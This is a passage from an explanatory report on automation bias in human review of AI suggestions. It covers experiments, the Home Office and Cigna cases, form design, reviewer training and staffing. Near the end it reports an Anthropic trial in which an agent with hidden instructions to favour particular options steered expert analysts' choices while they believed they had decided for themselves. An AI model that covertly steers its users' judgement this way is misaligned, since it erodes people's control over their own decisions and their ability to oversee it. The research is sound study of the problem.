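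This should not reassure an office much. Suppose the extra box had a similar effect on the careful team in the earlier example, lowering its catch rate from 60% to 50% and its overcorrection rate from 3% to 2%. The team would leave 40 wrong suggestions in the record instead of 32 and spoil about 18 right ones instead of 28. Total errors would fall slightly, from about 60 to 58. But if all the suggestions were "No", the office would file about nine fewer needless reports and miss eight more that it should have filed. That would be a worse result if a missed report does ten times the harm of a needless one, though the box might be worth having where a needless change does the greater harm.

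The other two features made no clear difference. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions were no more careful afterwards than those who began with three right ones, so an office can't assume that early errors will make its reviewers more careful. The bonus did not improve accuracy either. Beck and colleagues point out that it was small and that participants may have thought they couldn't reach the top 10%. They also suspect that most participants were already trying and that the task was hard.

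Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct ones, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Four in every seven suggestions were wrong, so scepticism improved accuracy more in this test than it would in most offices.

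Participants caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that broke the reporting rules. Figures from the wrong year or scope were nearly as easy to catch as wrong digits, and participants caught about 77% of them. Participants also rejected correct figures. The figure suggested for a table from BlackBerry was correct, but participants had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways to recognize this, and only 21% handled it correctly. A form's layout can affect how willing people are to reject a suggestion, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, and here even printing the rules on every screen was not enough.

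These percentages come from the 2025 preprint. The version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) has the same number of participants and the same main findings. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have made on their own. It was also short. Typing a number is a minor nuisance at first but may become a serious one after hundreds of repetitions, so the effect could well be larger in an office.

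### The Home Office's tool for immigration cases

The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases to its immigration enforcement staff. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on training manuals for the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the manuals, officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

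Such a rule has a sensible motive, because the people who maintain a tool can learn from rejections where it goes wrong, but learn little from notes that only say "agreed". However, the official has to do extra work each time he disagrees, and the emissions experiment suggests that he will then disagree less often. It is unknown whether this happened at the Home Office. Finding out would require data on how often officials rejected good and bad recommendations, and outsiders can't even read all of the documents. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of them to protect the operation of immigration controls. The Home Office had told the regulator that IPIC was part of its Business Rules programme, which is meant to digitise workflow and save staff time.

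On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the same regulator over the way IPIC and a second tool process migrants' personal data (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the systems that the Home Office was trialling or using.

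### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights around the world, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored every answer and every item of demographic data from 0 to 8, and an algorithm used the scores to choose the profile. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick from fixed answers. For example, the software offered 22 possible answers for the main obstacle to returning to work, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the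 third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

Clerks could override the profiles, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they rarely did. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. It seems that staff can pass on a machine's answers for years even if they think little of them. This is a different problem from excessive trust, and telling clerks that algorithms make mistakes would hardly have solved it.

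The low override rate alone doesn't prove that clerks failed to check. They entered the interview answers themselves, so a clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could have chosen a different obstacle from the list of 22, which wouldn't have counted as an override. It is unclear how many clerks did this, but any office whose staff enter the facts that the AI relies on should expect some of them to correct its answers this way, especially if changing the answer openly is more trouble.

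The clerks also could not have fixed everything themselves. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies in the system to decisions that officials made behind the scenes while developing the algorithm. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then scrapped the system.

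### Cigna's batch review of insurance claims

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna could deny claims in batches without opening a patient's file. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. The doctors used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which is more than a decade old and much simpler than a modern AI. The software checked each claim against Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness. If a claim didn't match, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a doctor for sign-off.

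Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 of them. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The company published a longer defence on its website in July 2023, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

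Batch review was attractive because it saved money. A denial normally went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it less expensive to pay small claims. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one test of nerve function without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Batch approval made denials easy and left patients to contest them by appealing, which Cigna expected only 5% to do. A doctor in Maryland who appealed had to go through two rounds before an outside reviewer found, seven months after his $350 blood test, that the test had been justified.

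At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 45 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors. He may be right that a full review isn't worth the money for a cheap blood test, but the company could then have denied those claims automatically and said so, where the law allowed it. Instead, the letter to the Maryland patient carried a doctor's signature and told him that his test was not medically necessary.

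No court has yet ruled on whether the process was lawful. Two Cigna members brought a class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge let the case go ahead but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for certifying the class by 29 October. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

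### What the remedies cost

The table gives rough times for 1,000 records, based on three minutes per review, two seconds per extra click, thirty seconds per short written reason and 76 rejected suggestions, the number the careful team rejects. The evidence is mostly indirect because Beck and colleagues tested the extra burden but not ways to remove it.

| Change to the form | Added time | Evidence |
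|---|---|---|
| No preselected answer | About half an hour | Defaults influence choices in many settings; the emissions experiment did not vary this |
| A reason for every answer, "Yes" or "No" | About 8 hours | Indirect: death-certificate verifiers did well when they expected someone to review their work |
| A reason for a random 10% of answers | About 50 minutes | Indirect, as above |
| No bulk approval | Up to 50 hours | Cigna's case shows the problem, but it is not a test of the remedy |
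| A "cannot tell" option | About 8 hours, if officers use it for 5% of records and a specialist spends ten minutes on each | The emissions experiment did not include one |
| A second person enters the corrections | About 4 hours | Beck and colleagues propose it but did not test it |

### Leaving both answers unselected

There is little reason to preselect "Yes" or "No", because leaving both empty takes almost no extra effort. For a two-way classification, the office should also have the officer answer the question itself ("Reportable?") rather than whether she agrees with the AI. Either answer then takes one click, and neither counts as a correction.

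Leaving the field empty probably helps only modestly, because it removes the default but people still anchor on the AI's visible answer. In the emissions experiment, half the participants could mark a figure as incorrect as easily as correct, and they still mishandled about a third of the suggestions.

Making accepting and rejecting take equal effort is harder with more than two categories. An officer who rejects "minor injury" may have to search a list of 300 codes for the right one. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that one group only judges whether suggestions are right and another corrects the rejected ones. The second person has to read the record again, which accounts for the four hours in the table, but will also notice some of the correct suggestions that the first person rejected by mistake. An office could similarly have a colleague write the forty-minute report,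 so that the officer who decides an incident is reportable doesn't create more work for herself.

### Asking for reasons both ways

Offices that want reasons usually collect them only for rejections, because rejections are rare. In the example, 76 short reasons take 38 minutes, while a reason for every record takes more than eight hours. But the office could pick 76 records at random and have the officer give a reason for whichever answer she chose. This would also take 38 minutes, and disagreeing with the AI would no longer take more work than agreeing. Only about six of the 76 would be rejections, so the people who maintain the AI would learn less about its mistakes, but they could get that information by reading the rejected records.

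The form should ask for a reason only after the officer has chosen her answer. If she could see beforehand which records needed a reason, she might save her attention for those. She should still be able to change her answer when the request appears, and the software can count how often she does. Frequent changes would suggest that she is not examining the other records properly.

If the form has a free-text box for reasons, officers will soon paste in "Agreed, not reportable" from the previous record. The form could instead ask the officer to quote the sentence in the email that decides the question, which is harder to fake. When the answer is "No", there is often no such sentence, so the officer could tick the conditions in the reporting rule that she checked. Ticking boxes can become a habit too, so someone would have to compare a few of the ticks with the files.

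Extra effort from reviewers is most likely to help when it goes into reading. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture in which highlighting possible errors in AI-written text made staff more accurate, and they did not take significantly longer. Highlighting makes reviewers slow down at a doubtful passage whether they then accept or reject the suggestion, whereas a box that appears only when they reject it slows them down after they have already found the problem.

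### Ending bulk approval

This is the most expensive change on the list. For an office that has been clearing records in batches, nearly all of the cost is for the review it already claimed to do. If the office can't afford that review, it can let the software classify the batch, label the records as automatically classified, and have people check a sample.

A person can decide some batches at once. If forty incident reports describe the same power cut, the officer can read the facts once and apply her decision to all forty, provided she first confirms that they belong together. This is different from approving forty unrelated records because the AI gave them all the same answer.

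Removing the "approve all" button doesn't ensure that officers read each record, because they can still open one and confirm it two seconds later. Disabling the confirm button for ten seconds would add nearly three hours per 1,000 records, and the emissions experiment gives little support for doing so. Participants' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy, though a fuller analysis that adjusted for other factors found slower participants somewhat more accurate. Participants also spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. Time on the screen evidently isn't all spent finding errors, and officers who have to wait may not use the delay to check the record.

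### Adding a "cannot tell" option

An officer who can choose only "Yes" or "No" has to guess when an attachment won't open or a rule is unclear, and the AI's answer is the easiest guess to defend. A third option lets her record that she can't decide from the file. The BlackBerry table is the kind of case that should go to a specialist, because most participants didn't know enough to judge it.

But they may not have known they lacked it. A "cannot tell" button will not help reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer, as the overconfident fact-checkers did.

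If the option takes one click and removes the record from the officer's queue, she may use it for anything tedious. If it requires a supervisor's approval, she will go back to guessing. A reasonable compromise is to have her select from a short list what is missing (a document, a fact, or the meaning of the rule), which takes a few seconds and shows the next person where to start.

If the software enters the AI's "No" when nobody has dealt with a "cannot tell" record by the deadline, the result is the same as accepting the suggestion. The record should instead stay open and be assigned to someone with the time and knowledge to settle it. If the reporting deadline arrives first, that person should choose the less harmful answer, which for a possible data breach will often be to report it.

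## Selecting, warning and training reviewers

Two officers using the same form can catch very different shares of the AI's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A manager can choose reviewers who know more, warn them about the AI, train them, hold them to account or give them fewer cases.

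### Subject expertise

Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, though often less than managers hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, people made fewer errors on the same questions, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors may therefore have done better with the AI because they were more willing to disagree with it, not because they knew more of the answers.

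Even experts can defer more to an AI than to a colleague, but the 22% difference that Goulas and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* is easy to misread. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise, with its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an algorithm had. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers calculated

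gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

In the harsh version, the average distance from the fair grade was 1.386 points on a ten-point scale when the suggested grade came from a "colleague" and 1.586 when it came from an "algorithm", a difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' age, experience, subject and other characteristics, the difference rose to 0.302 points, which is 22% of 1.386. The 22% is the relative increase in the average distance from the fair grade, not in the number of teachers who accepted the AI's grade. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

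The proposed grade seems to have mattered more than its supposed source. It was three points too low, and teachers' final grades were about one and a half points from the fair grade regardless of who had supposedly proposed it, even though they only had to count the right answers. Only teachers took part in the experiment, so it can't show how much expertise protects people.

The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between subgroups are uncertain, but an office should not assume that the staff most confident with technology will be the best at checking the AI's suggestions.

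A better way to choose reviewers is to test candidates on 50 old incidents with known answers, without showing them AI suggestions. At three minutes per incident, the test takes two and a half hours. It will identify someone who can't apply the reporting rule and would have little basis for rejecting a wrong "No" from the AI, but it won't reliably separate two good candidates.

### Familiarity with AI

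*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the human or AI adviser as highly competent.

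Jacobs and colleagues found a similar difference among clinicians in a 2021 study, cited in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Neither study assigned people their level of knowledge, so the results don't show whether teaching reviewers about AI would change their behaviour.

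Familiarity can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users of all skill levels overestimated their performance, and the AI-literate users overestimated it most. Asking applicants how well they understand AI is therefore a poor way to select reviewers.

### Warning reviewers about errors

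A warning is easy to give, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain that tested whether it works. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's suggestions and then 25 without them. Ten of the AI's suggestions were wrong, always on samples with the same mix of cells. The table gives participants' error rates on samples with that mix.

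| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

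Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's errors over its accuracy. The results of their first experiment were in that direction, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages was not statistically significant. In the second, a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes clearly reduced participants' errors.

The third experiment repeated that message and added a group who worked without AI. The AI's wrong suggestions raised the error rate about 30 percentage points above that group's, and the warning reduced this increase by only three points, which could be due to chance. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the gap for warned participants was smaller and not statistically significant. However, the difference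 between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough to stop people from following its wrong suggestions. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. However, nobody had told them which samples to distrust.

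A warning about the AI's specific weak spots may therefore work better. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by Puppart and Aru, a short text explaining that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. A compliance office could tell its officers, "The AI often misses lost paper files", if its own tests showed that. Cues about individual cases also improved doctors' scores in the traffic-light trial.

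The Deusto warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples the AI had classified correctly, though most of those samples were easy. An office can reasonably include a warning, and "about 80 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong" is probably better wording than "92% accurate". It should still assume that reviewers will catch the same share of AI errors as they did without the warning, until it measures an improvement in its own reviews.

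### Training in AI literacy

General lessons about AI can make people reject more of its answers without making them better at finding the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

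| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Literacy text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The rise in right answers rejected was statistically significant, but the fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. If reviewers of the 1,000 incidents in the earlier example changed by the same amounts, they would catch about six more of the 80 wrong suggestions and wrongly reject about 163 more of the 920 right ones. Compliance officers may respond differently from students deciding whether to trust ChatGPT's maths, but the calculation shows why an office should measure both kinds of error after a course.

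When students rejected a wrong answer, they then picked from the four remaining options, one of which was right. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right option 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. So many of the rejections probably came from general distrust rather than from finding the mistake.

Other studies had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru's experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

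Longer courses don't always prevent automation bias. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed 20 hours of training, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the effect, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

For a compliance office, an hour of training reviewers on the reporting rule and twenty of the AI's real mistakes is probably more useful than an hour on how language models work. In the emissions experiment, people missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules. But no study in this report has compared the two kinds of training, so the office should measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overcorrect, before and after training.

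### Telling people they are accountable

Many procedures include a line such as "The reviewer remains responsible for the final decision." Early experiments suggest that accountability can help, but this line alone may not create it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what students in a flight simulator believed they would have to answer for. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

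In *Automation Bias*, the same research group (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) placed similar demands on professional airline pilots, but these made no significant difference to performance. A later analysis found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable might have made them more careful, or careful pilots might be more likely to report feeling accountable.

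Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that little research examines accountability when people work with automation. The closest recent test concerned hiring. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing ratings of a candidate on several factors instead of a single score did, perhaps because this gave users something to check.

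A plausible explanation is that people check more when they expect someone to ask how they reached a decision, and a general reminder of responsibility doesn't make them expect that. The death-certificate verifiers who did unexpectedly well also knew that someone would look at their work. A supervisor could pick two records a week from each officer, including ones where the officer accepted the AI's suggestion, and ask what evidence the officer based the decision on.

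Managers should also consider what staff are already held accountable for. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. If an officer's appraisal depends on how many cases she clears each day, telling her that she is responsible for her decisions is unlikely to outweigh that pressure.

### Working out the minutes per case

No warning or course can help an officer who doesn't have time to open the email. The calculation is simple:

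minutes per case = (reviewers × review minutes per day − time spent on rejected suggestions) / cases per day

Suppose an office receives 600 incidents a day and has three reviewers. Each works seven and a half hours, but meetings, breaks and other duties take 90 minutes, leaving 360 minutes each for review, or 1,080 in total. If they reject 7.6% of suggestions, as the careful team did, and each rejection takes another five minutes to write up, they spend 230 minutes on 46 rejections. That leaves 850 minutes to review 600 incidents, or about 85 seconds per incident.

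If a proper review takes three minutes, the office needs 1,800 minutes a day for reading and 230 for rejections. That is work for 5.6 reviewers, so it needs six. With three, it can properly review about 320 incidents a day, which it should choose by the expected harm of an error. It can classify the other 280 automatically and label them as automatically classified.

The office should get the three-minute figure by timing competent staff as they classify incidents without AI. It should also repeat the calculation for its busiest day. If 900 incidents arrive on a Monday, the same three reviewers have only about 49 seconds for each, even if the weekly average is adequate.

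More time doesn't guarantee better checking. Puppart and Aru found that students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right answers rejected more of them. These are correlations, so confused students may have been slower. In the emissions experiment, time had little relation to accuracy. Reviewers need enough time to check, but the office still has to test whether they do. They should also be free of phone duty during that time, since complacency is most common when other tasks compete for attention.

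### Rare errors and bored reviewers

When the AI improves, each reviewer sees fewer mistakes. An officer who checks 100 suggestions a day sees eight wrong ones if the error rate is 8%, but one if it is 1%. At 0.1%, she may go two weeks without seeing one.

Reviewers who miss a larger share of the AI's errors when errors are rare are partly responding reasonably to the odds. Suppose an odd detail, such as an attachment that the summary doesn't mention, appears in 60% of the records the AI gets wrong and 4% of those it gets right. If the AI is wrong on 80 of 1,000 records, the detail appears in 48 wrong records and about 37 right ones, so a record with the detail is more likely wrong than right. If the AI is wrong on only 10, the detail appears in 6 wrong records and about 40 right ones, so a record with the detail has only a 13% chance of being wrong. An officer who rejects only suggestions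 that are probably wrong would act on the detail at the higher error rate and ignore it at the lower one.

That would be sensible if all errors did equal harm. But if a missed report is ten times as harmful as a needless one, the earlier threshold of about 9% applies, so a 13% chance is enough to justify reporting. An instruction such as "report if you think there is a one in ten chance that the rule applies" gives officers this threshold, whereas telling them to "be vigilant" doesn't.

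Reviewers may also stop looking for errors. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026), Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business said that when someone checks a system every day and finds nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out." The article also reports a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and staff using unapproved AI (17%).

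The survey measures what bankers worry about, not how many errors their reviewers miss. Hall's remark is also an expert's opinion, though it fits the experiment in which students missed about half of the rare cancerous cells. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer said that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

Hall suggested giving reviewers ownership of the work so that they see why it matters. That may keep people interested, but it can't make a one-in-10,000 error easy to find. When errors are that rare, using a rule to pick out the most dangerous records for a full reading is more promising than having someone skim all of them.

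### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers who only confirm answers get little practice at classifying cases, and over time may become less able to tell when the AI is wrong. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarises a four-week MIT study in which 67 people judged whether headlines and images were real or manipulated. They were 21% more likely to judge correctly with AI assistance, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3%.

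The Deusto experiments suggest that judgement can also deteriorate because people learn the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 6% among people who had never seen its suggestions. An officer who confirms a hundred wrong decisions about lost paper files may likewise come to believe that such losses aren't reportable.

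Skill doesn't necessarily disappear quickly. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' unaided accuracy held steady, but the experiment lasted only one session, and none of these studies followed office reviewers who spent months only confirming answers.

An office can give its staff practice with little extra work, because it already needs people to classify a random sample of cases without AI to check the system's accuracy. If the three reviewers share a sample of 5% of their 320 daily incidents, the work takes about 48 minutes a day in total. Comparing their answers with an expert's every few months would show whether their unaided accuracy is falling.

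### Which measures to pay for

The costs below are for the team of three reviewers.

| Measure | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Enough minutes to read each record | Three more reviewers, or fewer cases | A practical necessity, though extra time alone may not improve accuracy |
| Reviewers who can classify cases unaided | 7.5 hours of testing | Fairly good: experts usually catch more errors, but still miss many |
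| A general warning | Almost none | Mixed: it helped in one Deusto experiment and barely helped in the next |
| Examples of the AI's known weak spots | 3 hours | Indirect |
| A general AI literacy course | 60 hours for a 20-hour course | Mixed, with a risk of more overcorrection |
| A statement that the reviewer is responsible | Almost none | Mostly customary; it did not help in the hiring experiment |
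| Questions about a few past decisions | About an hour a week | Indirect, from older experiments on accountability |
| Regular unaided classification | 48 minutes a day | Plausible protection against skill loss, but untested |

In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney also recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and occasionally bringing in outside experts. These ideas are reasonable but rest on professional judgement, and rotation could move the work to people who know the rules less well. An office with money for only one improvement should usually spend it on giving knowledgeable people enough time, even if they then review fewer cases.

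## Recording who decided and on what grounds

An office that gives its officers three minutes per incident will want to know afterwards how they used the time. An entry such as "Reviewed by J. Osei, 12 May, 10:42" doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether or not she read the file.

Counting approvals doesn't help much either. The blogger mvidmar reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approved 93% of its requests for permission to act, and attributes this to habit. Habit may be the reason, but careful users would have approved about as many if 93% of the requested actions were harmless.

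When a manager shows an auditor 1,000 entries like Osei's as proof of compliance, the entries prove only that officers completed the procedure. They can also mislead people outside the office, as the doctor's signature on Cigna's denial letter could have.

### When confirmed answers become precedents and test data

Unexamined decisions do more harm when an office reuses them. Suppose the AI wrongly treats lost paper files as not reportable, and officers confirm forty of these answers. A new officer who searches the database for guidance will find forty "No" decisions by her colleagues. These will look like settled practice, even though they could all come from the same AI mistake.

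The same thing can happen when the office uses its records to test the AI. Every suggestion that officers accepted then counts as right, and every suggestion they changed counts as wrong. The AI's apparent error rate is therefore just the override rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers change:

apparent error rate = *c* × *e* + *o* × (1 − *e*)

In the earlier example, the AI got 80 of 1,000 records wrong. The hurried team changed only about 17 suggestions, so counting changes as errors would make the AI's error rate look like 1.7% instead of 8%. The careful team changed about 76, which gives 7.6%. That is close to the true rate only by luck, because about 28 of those 76 suggestions were right and the team left about 32 wrong ones unchanged.

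A better model would do badly on this test. If the office tested a flawless replacement against the hurried team's records, every one of the 81 wrong entries would count as an error by the new model, while the old one would appear to make only 17. If the office instead trained the new model on those records, the training data would include 72 of the old model's mistakes as correct answers. Offices train models on past decisions, as the State Department did for its cables.

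Removing inattentive reviewers' answers would not necessarily solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues mixed simple comprehension questions into their tagging task. Participants failed 11.6% of them, and this share did not change significantly when people saw GPT-4's suggestions. People apparently understood the task equally well with and without the suggestions, but produced different labels when they saw them.

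For testing, the office can use the cases its staff classify unaided. The daily 5% sample suggested earlier would supply about 350 a month. Confirmed records may still be useful for training, since most are right, but a new model trained on them would mainly learn to reproduce the old model's suggestions.

### The Anthropic trial

A recent trial gives reason to doubt that requiring a written explanation solves the problem, even though the officer has to say why she chose an answer. People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption at Anthropic in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026.

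In one trial, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it. They all knew causal inference, the statistics of estimating what effect something has had. Of the analysts, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to 新智元's Chinese report on the trial, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The cooperative's board would expand the programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices on which competent people could differ.

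| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those in the programme | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |

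Each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent would lean towards.

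On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it (86% against 14%). The result would be the same if the coin flip that determined the agent's option had settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts had made the other 28% without regard to the agent.

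Analysts who had already stated a view also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The 60% probably comes from only about two dozen decisions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that the agent gave its opinion first on 77% of the 200 decisions. An analyst could therefore have taken a side first on only about 46, and the agent would have disagreed on roughly half of those.

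The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about the influence of AI, but none suspected a coin flip.

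### How far the trial's results apply

Both options were defensible in every decision, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial therefore doesn't measure automation bias in the strict sense. Some analysts may have considered the agent's argument and found it convincing, and the results don't distinguish them from those who followed the agent without weighing its argument.

The agent was also instructed to argue for one option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An agent without such instructions might argue less one-sidedly, but it would still favour particular options. When the researchers ran one without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of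 runs. In the trial, the coin flips spread the agent's influence over both options, but in an office with a single model, the same leaning could appear in every file.

The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. People who know the subject might resist the effect more, although IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced it. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

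The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. It raised the share of analysts choosing the favoured option by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). One likely reason is that the board's threshold left analysts less discretion once they had an estimate, though their earlier choices had shaped that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

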